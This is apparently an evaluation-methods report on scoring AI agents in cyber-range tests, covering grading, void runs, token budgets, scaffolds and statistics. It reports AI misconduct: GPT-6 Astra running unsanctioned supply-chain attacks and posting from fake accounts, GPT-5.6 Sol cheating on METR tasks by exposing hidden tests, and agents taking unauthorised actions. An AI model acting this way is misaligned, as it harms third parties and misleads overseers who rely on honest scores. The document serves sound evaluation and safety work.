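Software can't settle every case, partly because agents may take a route that nobody foresaw. AISI counted the Zero Energy runs as successes even though the router fault had let the agents skip the outward-facing hosts. A milestone for breaking into an outward-facing host would need a third value, "bypassed", besides "reached" and "not reached". Otherwise, readers might think the agents had tried those hosts and failed.

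Partial success is easier to score if the rules set a threshold. If the rules require the agent to stop a pump for 60 seconds and the agent stops it for only 20, the run fails. The evaluators can describe the partial success in their report, but they shouldn't lower the threshold after seeing it.

Intent is the hardest to judge. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which language models simulated the whole environment. AISI wanted to know whether the agent would attack targets outside the permitted area, for example by slipping malicious code into software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

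GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Graders might disagree about whether this was a misunderstanding or an excuse, but they can still count the attack, so the rate should be based on what the model did and the written limits. Graders can classify the apparent intent separately and attach the relevant passages. AISI also warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which no grading rule can correct for.

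If the limits on agents are unclear, a grader may not be able to tell even whether an agent broke them. AISI investigated an incident during a trial of 122 runs, which tested seven models on two ranges. The task instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But OpenAI notes that AISI had also given the agents live internet access to download tools, without telling them exactly how they could use it. AISI considers this a possible cause of the incident. A grader would have to judge whether an agent's use of the internet was allowed, with no written rule to go by.

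*UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a total of 19 actions for the incident. Nineteen actions in 122 runs would be about 0.16 per run, but the share of runs with at least one could be lower than 16%, since a single run may have contained several. Evaluators should publish both the number of actions and the share of runs with at least one.

### Graders and how to check them

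The evaluators should write the grading rules and try them on pilot runs before the first run that counts, then not change them. Each rule needs an example of an action that counts and one that narrowly doesn't. For "attacks an off-limits machine", trying a password would count, but looking up the machine's address would not.

Someone who does no grading then shuffles the transcripts and removes the models' names from them. Otherwise, a grader who expects the newer model to do better may give it the benefit of the doubt. Models have recognisable writing styles, so after grading, graders should guess which model produced each transcript. If there were two models and the graders guessed right much more than half the time, hiding the names didn't work.

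Two people should grade the same sample independently. Suppose they each read 60 transcripts and look for unwanted acts. Both find one in 9 transcripts, neither finds one in 45, and each finds one in 3 where the other doesn't. They agree on 54 of 60, or 90%, which sounds excellent. But each grader flagged 20% of the transcripts, so they would have agreed on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

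kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The graders agreed on 90% of the transcripts and would have agreed on 68% by chance, so their agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The graders should discuss the six transcripts on which they disagreed. If the rule is unclear, they should clarify it and grade every transcript again, including those they agreed on.

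People can't read hundreds of long transcripts in full, so an AI grader has to do the first reading. The grader will make mistakes, which matter most when the act it is looking for is rare. If 20 of 200 runs contain an unwanted act, a grader that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs will flag 18 real cases and 9 false ones. The measured rate would be 13.5% instead of the true 10%.

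People can remove the false alarms by reading all 27 flagged transcripts. The two missed cases are harder to find, because a random sample of 50 from the 173 unflagged transcripts has about an even chance of containing neither. A more efficient check is to give the AI grader separate transcripts in which people have already found such acts and count how many it misses. This check should cover every model in the trial, because a grader that misses more of one model's acts than another's would distort the comparison.

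An AI grader should rely on commands and server logs rather than on the agent's own summary of what it did. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts to post comments arguing against accurate security reviews. An agent that does this to reviewers inside a scenario might also write a misleading summary for the grader.

### Gaming the score

Human teams also game scores. According to Pihelgas, blue teams in Locked Shields set up dummy services that answered any request, and some replaced a whole website with static copies of its pages, which looked normal but no longer had a database behind them.

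The organisers responded with more thorough checks. For an online shop, a program logs in, puts items in the basket, pays and confirms that the order appears in the customer's history. These checks are harder to cheat, but they are hard to repair and can wrongly report a working site as broken.

The organisers also hide the scoring server so that a team can't let it through the firewall and block everyone else, including the red team. The server changes its public addresses every 5 to 10 minutes, varies the interval between checks and identifies itself as a Firefox browser.

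METR (2026), from a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, shows how much an AI agent's cheating can affect a result. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long people would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It doesn't measure how long the agent can run.

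METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its preliminary answers to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

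| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Such an estimate depends heavily on long tasks, which are few. In January, 31 of METR's 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. Discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

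Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model succeeds without cheating, which understates its ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means. Discarding attempts that involved cheating makes sense only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on those it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts removes likely failures and overstates the model's ability.

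Evaluators face the same choice on a cyber range. If an agent completes the task as intended in five of ten runs, fails in three and reads the answer from the scoring system in two, its success rate is 50%, 63% or 70%, depending on whether evaluators count those last two runs as failures, exclude them or count them as successes. Evaluators who want to know whether the agent can break into the network should report 50% as the main result and publish the other two figures beside it. They should then close the loophole and start a new series of runs for every model, including those that didn't use it.

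Pihelgas suggests comparing the uptime results with the red team's reports. If a service is recorded as running but attacks on it fail as if it were offline, it may be a dummy. Evaluators of AI agents can similarly check whether an agent that reached the final goal also passed the milestones that should come before it. If there is no trace of them, someone needs to read the transcript to see whether the agent found a new route to the goal or got hold of the answer key.

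### Void runs

Some runs should not count, such as one in which a power failure shuts down the range. The rules have to define these cases beforehand, because people look harder for reasons to discard a run when its result disappoints them.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, and short network interruptions affected three of the successful runs and three of the failed ones. The evaluators examine only the failures, find the interruptions and drop those three runs, which raises the success rate from 50% to 59% (10 of 17). If they replace the three runs instead, and new runs succeed half the time, the expected rate is still about 58%. A rule that voided every interrupted run would leave seven successes in 14 runs, and the rate would stay at 50%.

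A written rule could cover the most common cases as follows.

| Event | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A range machine fails for reasons unrelated to the agent | Void and repeat |
| The model provider's service is down for more than an hour | Void and repeat |
| The agent crashes a server or locks itself out | Count |
| The model refuses the task or stops partway for safety reasons | Count, and report separately |
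| The agent reaches its token limit | Count as unfinished |

The person who decides whether a run is void should see the range's technical logs but not the result. An agent's own attack can crash a server, so if evaluators voided every run with a crash, they would leave out many of a careless agent's failures.

A rule for repeating runs can favour a model even when evaluators apply it consistently. *How Inference Compute* repeated every run in its main experiments in which a single model reply took more than 90 minutes. This rule prevented the researchers from choosing which runs to repeat based on their results. But if a model takes longest when it is struggling, the rule replaces some runs that would probably have failed with new attempts.

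How to score refusals depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a model succeeds in nine runs, fails in six and refuses in five, its success rate is 45% of all runs and 60% of those it attempted. The first figure describes what a user would get from the model as supplied. The second is closer to what the model could do if its refusals were bypassed, although the runs it refused might have gone differently from the others. AISI disabled the OpenAI models' safeguards for its tests on Zero Energy because it wanted to measure ability.

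Evaluators should publish how many runs they voided for each model, and why, so that readers can see how much those runs could affect the results. For GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower the success rate from 100% to 92%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

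## Comparing models on equal terms

Evaluators can attribute a difference in success rates to the models only if everything else was the same in both sets of runs. They can vary a condition on purpose if they vary it the same way for every model. Each of the following can create a difference unrelated to the models' ability.

| Condition | How it can make one model look better |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Two versions share a product name, and the evaluators test the weaker one |
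| Scaffold | The software suits one model's habits |
| Prompt | The evaluators improved the instructions while watching only one of the models fail |
| Tools | One agent gets a ready-made attack program, and the other has to write its own |
| Token budget | One model's runs end just before they would have succeeded |
| Time limit | One provider's computers answer more slowly |
| Safeguards | One model refuses steps that another, supplied without safeguards, carries out |
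| Human help | Someone restarts a stuck program for one agent but not for the other |
| Range version | A repair makes the network easier or harder between the two sets of runs |

Evaluators can often adjust how much a model reasons before it answers, too, and they should keep that setting fixed along with the checkpoint. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats GPT-5 at high effort and at minimal effort as two different models.

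Time limits can give equally able models different scores. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy. With a 24-hour limit, at least half of the GPT-6 Astra runs would have failed, while at least half of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs would still have succeeded. Limits on single commands can also affect scores. In the software and mathematics tests of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, any tool call longer than 180 seconds ended with an error. On a cyber range, such a rule would penalise an agent that tries passwords in one long command, but not one that runs the same job in the background.

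Better tools can raise a score without any progress in the model. Anthropic tested models on simulated networks with and without an attack toolkit called Incalmo, and it lists improvements to such tools as a separate way for attack abilities to grow. Traces of an earlier run can also raise a score. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what another model had already done to the target.

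Changes to a test are easy to miss in published results. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and earlier models on one version of its capture-the-flag tests, and GPT-5 and later models on a reworked one. Organisations also define success differently. AISI reports the average success of single attempts, OpenAI counts one of its own cyber ranges as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, and Anthropic allows eight attempts on a test with financial software. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts would score 10% under AISI's rule, 81% under OpenAI's and 57% under Anthropic's.

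Readers often can't check whether models were compared on equal terms. *How Inference Compute* reviewed 61 publications that reported scores on its benchmarks and found that 69% did not state a token limit and 77% did not state a time limit.

### One name, two systems

The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview have been confused because they share a name. Some commentators concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, they weren't necessarily wrong, because some of the tests they relied on had used the early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5.

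Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that the checkpoint available to Anthropic's partners in April was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mixing the two checkpoints in one comparison would have obscured most of that gap.

Evaluators should record the provider's exact identifier for the model, the date of each run and all settings. If the provider offers only a general name that can point to a new version at any time, evaluators should ask the provider to keep one version available until the trial ends.

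### Why the token budget can change the ranking

AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens on short tasks so that it can compare new results with old ones, but acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

The low limit would be useless on AISI's ranges, where a run can use up to 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A trial that stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions, and its evaluators might have concluded that the models were equally incapable.

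Even when both models score above zero, the budget can decide which one comes out ahead. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that on its short tasks each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Over the range of budgets where this holds,

s(B) = s₀ + g × log₂(B / B₀)

where s₀ is the success rate at a starting budget B₀, and g is the gain from each doubling. Suppose model A succeeds in 30% of runs at 2.5 million tokens and gains 3 points per doubling, while model B starts at 20% and gains 8. A leads by 10 points at 2.5 million tokens. The two are level at 10 million, with 36% each, and at 40 million B leads by 52% to 42%. Someone who tested at only one of these budgets would get a correct measurement and could still draw the wrong general conclusion.

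AISI found that older models gained less from larger budgets than newer ones. In *More compute, more capability*, it also estimated the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the estimated trend of progress was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. MIRI, an American AI safety organisation, adds in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that large models gain more per token on long, hard tasks, whereas smaller models gain more on easy ones. Two models' curves may therefore cross at very different budgets on different scenarios.

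A curve of results against tokens lets readers look up the result at the budget that matters to them, such as what a poorly funded attacker could afford. Whether the curve is still rising at the end can depend on the model checkpoint. In April, AISI wrote that Mythos Preview, in its early checkpoint, was still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens and that it expected further gains with more tokens. The later checkpoint levelled off before the limit.

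### Reading the published curves

AISI's plot for The Last Ones has one line per model, showing the average number of steps its runs completed at each level of token use. A dashed vertical line at 10 million tokens marks where the number of runs drops for several models. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each have 15 runs up to that point and five beyond it. GPT-5.3-Codex drops from ten runs to five. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each have ten runs throughout.

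The average number of steps completed can change just because some runs end. Suppose 15 runs average 8 steps at 10 million tokens. Ten of them stop there, and the five that continue happen to average 10 steps at that point. The plotted line then jumps by two steps, although no agent has completed another step. Evaluators who can't afford full-length runs for every model can avoid this by plotting the short and long runs as separate lines.

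The shaded band around each line extends from the worst run to the best at each token count, so it is useful to someone who worries about the best attempt. It is not a confidence interval, and it doesn't show where most of the runs lie, because one unusual run can set the edge.

The band also tends to widen with the number of runs. If results follow a normal distribution, the expected distance between the best and worst is about 2.3 standard deviations for five runs, 3.1 for ten and 3.5 for 15. A model with ten runs would therefore tend to get a wider band than an equally variable model with five. If a model drops from 15 runs to five, its band should shrink by about a third, which a reader could mistake for growing consistency. Overlapping bands also don't show that two models are equal. Checking that requires the tests in the next section.

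### Equal tokens or equal money

Evaluators also have to set how an agent may divide its tokens between attempts. In *How Inference Compute*, splitting the budget for a set of command-line tasks into ten attempts raised the average chance of at least one success from 66% to 72%, but it lowered the chance for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models in the study. On a long cyber range, splitting the budget can prevent any success, since ten runs of 10 million tokens would all have ended before any model had completed The Last Ones.

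Models given the same token budget can cost very different amounts to run. One full run on The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, as much as about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Equal token budgets are better for comparing how well two models use the same amount of work, but when the question is what an attacker can achieve with $1,000, it is fairer to spend the same amount on each model and let the cheaper one make more attempts.

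The cost per success can help in choosing a budget. It is high when the budget is very small, because hardly any run succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, but according to AISI it eventually rises again, when extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for routine use, but finding out the most a model can do requires raising the budget until the success rate levels off or the money runs out.

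### One common scaffold or the best for each model

When all the models use the same scaffold, differences in the software can't explain differences in their results. A common scaffold is also cheap and easy for others to reproduce, and it allows comparisons over several years. *How Inference Compute* used one simple scaffold and the same prompts for three generations of models from each of two companies, and presented the results as a lower bound on what the models could do.

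Using the same scaffold for every model can still help one and hold back another. *AgencyBench* (2026) tested models on ten scenarios with its own scaffold and with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better with Anthropic's scaffold than with the benchmark's own. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, did best with the benchmark's scaffold and 12.8% worse with OpenAI's.

The argument for testing each model with its best scaffold is that serious attackers would use it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports a score of about 33% on a software benchmark for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold using the same model scored 62.2%. The lower figure would badly mislead an organisation that wants to know the worst an attacker could do.

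But the best scaffolds often allow more computation and contain knowledge about the particular test. The result also depends on how much work evaluators put into tuning the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in one of its studies. If a third model gets only a day of tuning, its lower score may only reflect that difference. Evaluators who choose this approach should spend the same number of working days on each model, tune on practice networks that are not part of the trial, and change nothing once the counted runs begin.

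Chance can look like an effect of the scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds with the same model on 300 software repairs. The best solved 147 and all five together solved 184, a difference *ReCreate* attributes to the scaffolds. Five attempts with the same scaffold would probably have solved some of the extra 37 too. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o went from completing 10 of 15 customer-service tasks to 6 when the scaffold changed, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 11 to 13 when it was rerun with nothing changed.

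Hardy and colleagues measured the problem on nine benchmarks, with a reliability scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents, each a model with a particular scaffold, had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. More tasks would hardly help, because with an unlimited number of them the reliability of a model ranking is still only

R = V / (V + W/k)

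where V is how much the models differ on average over all scaffolds, W is how much results vary because some models suit some scaffolds better, and k is the number of scaffolds tested. If V and W are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks there are, and three give 0.75. None of the nine benchmarks is a cyber range, and each had only two or three scaffolds, so the exact figures are uncertain and may not hold for network attacks. The formula applies there all the same.

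The right scaffold therefore depends on what the evaluators want to compare. A company buying a finished product should test it with the scaffold that comes with it. Researchers who want to rank the models themselves should run all of them with the same scaffold, and then with at least one other, preferably from a different developer. If the ranking changes, they should report that it depends on the scaffold and not name a winner.

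### The order of the runs

Every model should attempt the same scenarios, because a model that is better overall can still do worse on some of them. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. If models attempted different scenarios, the choice of scenarios could determine which model scored higher.

The order of runs matters because a range can change during a trial without anyone noticing. A certificate may expire, a disk may fill up, or security software may react to old alerts, as it did in the experiments with Microsoft Defender. If such a change makes a scenario easier by two milestones, and all runs of model A come before it and all runs of model B after it, B gains two milestones that have nothing to do with its ability.

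Evaluators can prevent this by working in blocks. Each block contains one run of every model on every scenario, in random order, and the next block starts only after the previous one finishes. A change between blocks then affects all models equally. The random order guards against regular patterns, such as one model always running at night, when the provider's computers are less busy. If several runs take place at once, evaluators should also randomly assign copies of the network to models, since one copy may be on a slower machine.

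Every block should include an older model with known results. If that model used to average 20 milestones and now averages 14, something other than the new models has changed. A model with downloadable weights is best, as it is for an unchanged AI defender. It should succeed and fail often enough for a change in either direction to be visible. A single rerun of the older model is not enough, as the customer-service example shows.

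The older model also helps evaluators compare trials from different years. If it averages three milestones fewer than last year, the range has probably become harder, and evaluators shouldn't compare last year's scores directly with a new model's. Adding three milestones to the new model's score would be too simple, because the change in difficulty might affect a strong model less than a weak one. Rerunning last year's best models on the current range costs more but is much more reliable.

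### People as a standard of comparison

An exercise team cannot serve as a control group for comparing an AI agent with people. A control group does the same task as the other group under the same conditions, apart from the one thing under study, and assignment to the groups is random. The blue teams in Locked Shields defend networks, while the agent attacks one. The red team is also a poor match because its members specialise, talk to each other and prepare beforehand, so their attack times exclude much of the searching that an agent has to do during its run.

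Competitions have a similar weakness. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* calls the results of the NeuroGrid competition possibly the largest "controlled dataset" of its kind, but teams were not randomly assigned to use AI.

Most comparisons with people instead use the time an expert would need, which is either estimated or measured in a timed attempt. AISI timed experts on over a third of its short tasks and used estimates for the rest. It has only a few timed attempts for the six longest tasks, where comparing the newest models with people is most interesting. The 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate.

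Estimating how long an expert needs for a task takes little effort, but the person making the estimate may know the solution and forget how long it takes to find. A timed attempt includes the wrong turns, but some people never finish, so their times are censored like those of an agent's unfinished runs. If three of five experts need 6, 8 and 10 hours and two give up after 20, the average for those who finished is 8 hours, but the median for all five is 10.

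Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median time to a solution in competitions fell from 1,564 minutes in 2024 to 827 in 2026. The clock started with the event, so these times may include hours when teams slept or worked on something else. The company also warns that the mix of challenges changed.

Models and people can also be compared at equal cost. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a METR researcher who writes as joelbkr argues that AI models would often do much better if evaluators spent as much on them as on the people they are compared with. At an assumed $100 an hour, 20 hours of expert work would cost $2,000, which would pay for more than 20 full runs of Claude Opus 4.6.

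### RAND's trial with 157 people

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define a human uplift study as one that measures how AI affects human performance relative to the status quo, usually in a randomised controlled trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a human uplift study on cyber attacks that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, from novices to technically trained participants, attacked test systems. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The others were not allowed to use AI.

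The estimated effects of AI on completing the three full attack sequences were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest sequence, AI raised the completion rate by an estimated 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the two harder sequences, with or without AI. Those two therefore provide little evidence of how much AI helps, since participants could improve a good deal and still not finish.

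The trial's insignificant result doesn't show that AI made no difference, because with 157 people spread over two groups and more than one level of skill, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each sequence, which is a sign of such an effect. Counting the steps people complete can reveal this early progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, and those who had AI help with code got 0.88 steps further on average than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

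Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was significant. These figures need extra care because they include only people who finished, and randomisation makes the full groups comparable but not the subsets who finished. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, their times would count in the AI group, while similar people without AI would not finish and would be left out.

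Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further messages. The trial therefore measured the help people got from the products as supplied, not what an agent can do alone. RAND's later retest of the same challenges with Claude Code produced very different results.

A range owner who wants to answer both questions needs three groups with the same starting access, information and goal. These are people without AI, people with AI, and agents working alone. The owner should assign people to the two human groups at random. The difference in results between those groups is the uplift, and the difference between the agents and the people without AI shows how the agents compare with people. Anyone who takes part twice needs a second network of equal difficulty. *Challenges and solutions in using virtual testbeds to study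 hacker cognitive constraints* describes how researchers built matching sets of test networks for this purpose and used language models to fill them with different but realistic files.

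## Choosing the number of runs and scenarios

An agent with a true success rate of 30% will often do better or worse than 3 out of 10. If the runs are independent, the chance of exactly three successes is only 27%. There is a 15% chance of none or one, and a 15% chance of five or more. This sampling variation would occur even on a perfect range with perfect scoring. Its usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed success rate and the true one:

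standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true success rate and n the number of runs. For an agent with a 30% success rate and ten runs, it is 14.5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

Evaluators don't know the true success rate, p, so they have to estimate it from the number of successes. On The Last Ones, one Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and another in 6 of 10. The exact Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for 3 successes and 26% to 88% for 6. The checkpoint with 3 successes might therefore fail more than nine times in ten, or succeed almost two times in three.

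### Intervals for a small number of runs

The simplest error bars use a normal approximation. Evaluators replace p in the formula above with the observed success rate, then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from that rate. This works well with hundreds of runs and rates near 50%, but with one success in ten runs, the interval starts at −9%. When every run succeeds, as in GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 12 runs can't prove that the agent never fails.

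The last two columns below show how often each method's interval would contain the true rate in trials of ten runs. For a 95% interval, the figure should be about 95%.

| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 12 of 12 | Coverage if the true rate is 10% | Coverage if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2–58% | 30–90% | 100–100% | 65% | 84% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 7–65% | 26–88% | 74–100% | 99% | 99% |
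| Wilson | 11–60% | 31–83% | 76–100% | 93% | 92% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible beforehand | 11–61% | 31–83% | 75–100% | 93% | 92% |

The normal approximation does so badly at a true rate of 10% because 35% of ten-run trials would have no successes, and each of those would produce an interval from 0% to 0%.

The exact method's intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are usually wider than necessary. The Wilson method includes every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, and calculates the standard error from p itself. This keeps the interval between 0% and 100% and gives it a sensible width even when all the runs succeed. Its coverage can fall slightly below 95%, as the table shows.

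A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each success rate was before the runs. If one accepts the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in the interval. Many readers wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way. With few runs, however, the prior can change the estimate considerably. After 3 successes in 10 runs, the prior in the table gives an average estimate of 33%. If the evaluators also count an older version's 1 success in 10 runs as prior evidence, the estimate falls to 23%. Evaluators should publish the prior, and preferably a second result with a different one.

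For one agent on one scenario, the exact interval is the safest choice.

### Telling two models apart

Fisher's exact test compares two success counts without a normal approximation. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints succeeded in 9 of 20 runs between them, split 3 to 6. If the checkpoints were equally good, all 167,960 ways of choosing the 9 successful runs would be equally likely. In 62,120 of them, the split is at least as uneven as the one observed, which gives a p-value of 0.37, far above the usual limit of 0.05. Ten runs of each checkpoint therefore don't establish that the later one is better at The Last Ones, or that the two are equally good.

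Detecting large differences takes far fewer runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted Zero Energy only three times and failed each time, comparing those runs with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would still give a p-value of about 0.002.

Evaluators can calculate beforehand how likely a trial is to detect a difference of a given size. This probability is the trial's power, and the usual target is 80%. If two models' true success rates are 30% and 60%, ten runs per model give Fisher's test a power of only 12%. The better model would still have more successes in 88% of such trials, and the two would tie in 7%. Ten runs may therefore be enough for a company that has to pick one of two products and would lose little by picking the wrong one, but they are too few to support a published claim that one model is better.

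The usual approximation for the number of runs per model, with a power of 80% and a significance limit of 0.05, is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and m is their average. The last column assumes $85 per run, as for Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones.

| True success rates | Runs per model | Model fees for both models |
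|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 | $1,700 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 | $7,140 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 | $15,810 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 | $60,520 |

Fisher's test is more conservative than this approximation and needs about 49 runs per model for the second row. Evaluators should plan for the smallest difference that would change their decision. If they plan for the difference they hope to see, they will often do too few runs.

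Measuring progress in milestones or steps can reduce the number of runs needed. If two models differ by an average of 6 steps, as Claude Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint did on The Last Ones, and each model's results have a standard deviation of 6 steps, about 16 runs per model are enough. However, the trial would then compare average progress, and a model that gets further on average may not complete more runs.

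### One success in k runs, or success in all of them

A success rate of 30% can sound reassuring or alarming, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets.

| Measure | Formula for one scenario | With a 30% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | p | 30% |
| At least one success in k runs (pass@k) | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 97% for k = 10 |
| Success in all k runs (pass^k) | p^k | 2.7% for k = 3 |

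The second row applies to an attacker who can retry unnoticed. If defenders catch the attacker after the first failure, extra attempts don't help and the chance of getting in is 30%. An attacker who has to get into three similar networks without a single failure has a 2.7% chance.

Uncertainty about p makes these measures uncertain too. After 3 successes in 10 runs, the exact interval for p puts the chance of at least one success in ten runs between 50% and almost 100%, and the chance of three successes in a row between 0.03% and 28%.

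Cubing the observed rate also tends to overestimate the chance of three successes in a row. If the true rate is 30%, the correct value is 2.7%, but the cube of the observed rate averages 4.7% over many ten-run trials because the few trials with unusually many successes raise the average. The standard remedy is to count groups of runs. Ten runs contain 120 possible groups of three, and if three runs succeeded, only one group consists entirely of successes, so the estimate is 1/120, or 0.8%. This method needs many more runs than the group size, k. With ten runs and k = 10, there is only one group, so a single success raises the estimate of "at least one success" to 100%.

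The formulas in the table apply to one scenario at a time and can give wrong results when applied to an average over many. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026), twelve models played 119 Chinese chess endgames against a chess program, with three attempts at each. The model could force a win in every position. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 22.1% of its games when it could see the board after each move. If its chance of winning had been the same in every position, it would have won at least once in 52.7% of the positions and all three times in 1.1%. The actual figures were 38.7% and 5.9%, because some positions suited it much better than others.

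To average over several scenarios, a range owner should therefore calculate these measures for each scenario and then average them. Otherwise the result exaggerates how much an attacker gains by retrying and understates how reliable the agent is on the networks it can handle.

### More runs or more scenarios

Evaluators who can afford 20 runs could run two scenarios ten times each, or twenty scenarios once each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive a formula for this choice. With S scenarios and R runs of each,

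variance of the mean = B/S + W/(S × R)

B is the variance of the agent's true success rates between scenarios, and W is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. The standard error is the square root of the result. As in the formula for human defenders, more runs reduce only the second term.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of runs on average, and its true success rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. B is then 0.25², or 0.0625. The total variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so W is 0.21 − 0.0625, or 0.1475.

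| Design | Standard error for scenarios of this kind | Standard error for these scenarios only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 scenarios, 10 runs each | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 10 scenarios, 2 runs each | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 20 scenarios, 1 run each | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The last column leaves out B/S because a claim about the chosen scenarios alone involves no uncertainty about other scenarios. A ministry that has built a copy of its own network can therefore do all its runs on that copy. Conclusions about company networks in general require more scenarios. With two, the standard error in the first column would stay above 0.17 even after a million runs.

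Milletarì and Kundu treat the scenarios as independent random draws from a larger population. Ten variants of one network, with new names and passwords, aren't independent draws. The formula would count them as ten scenarios, but they provide little more evidence about other networks than one does. Milletarì and Kundu also point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

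One run per scenario has the lowest standard error, but it can't show whether the agent is unreliable on every network or reliable on only some of them. Two or three runs of each scenario begin to separate these cases. New scenarios also cost much more than extra runs. The number of runs per scenario that gives the smallest standard error for the money is

R = √((W/B) × (cost of a scenario / cost of a run))

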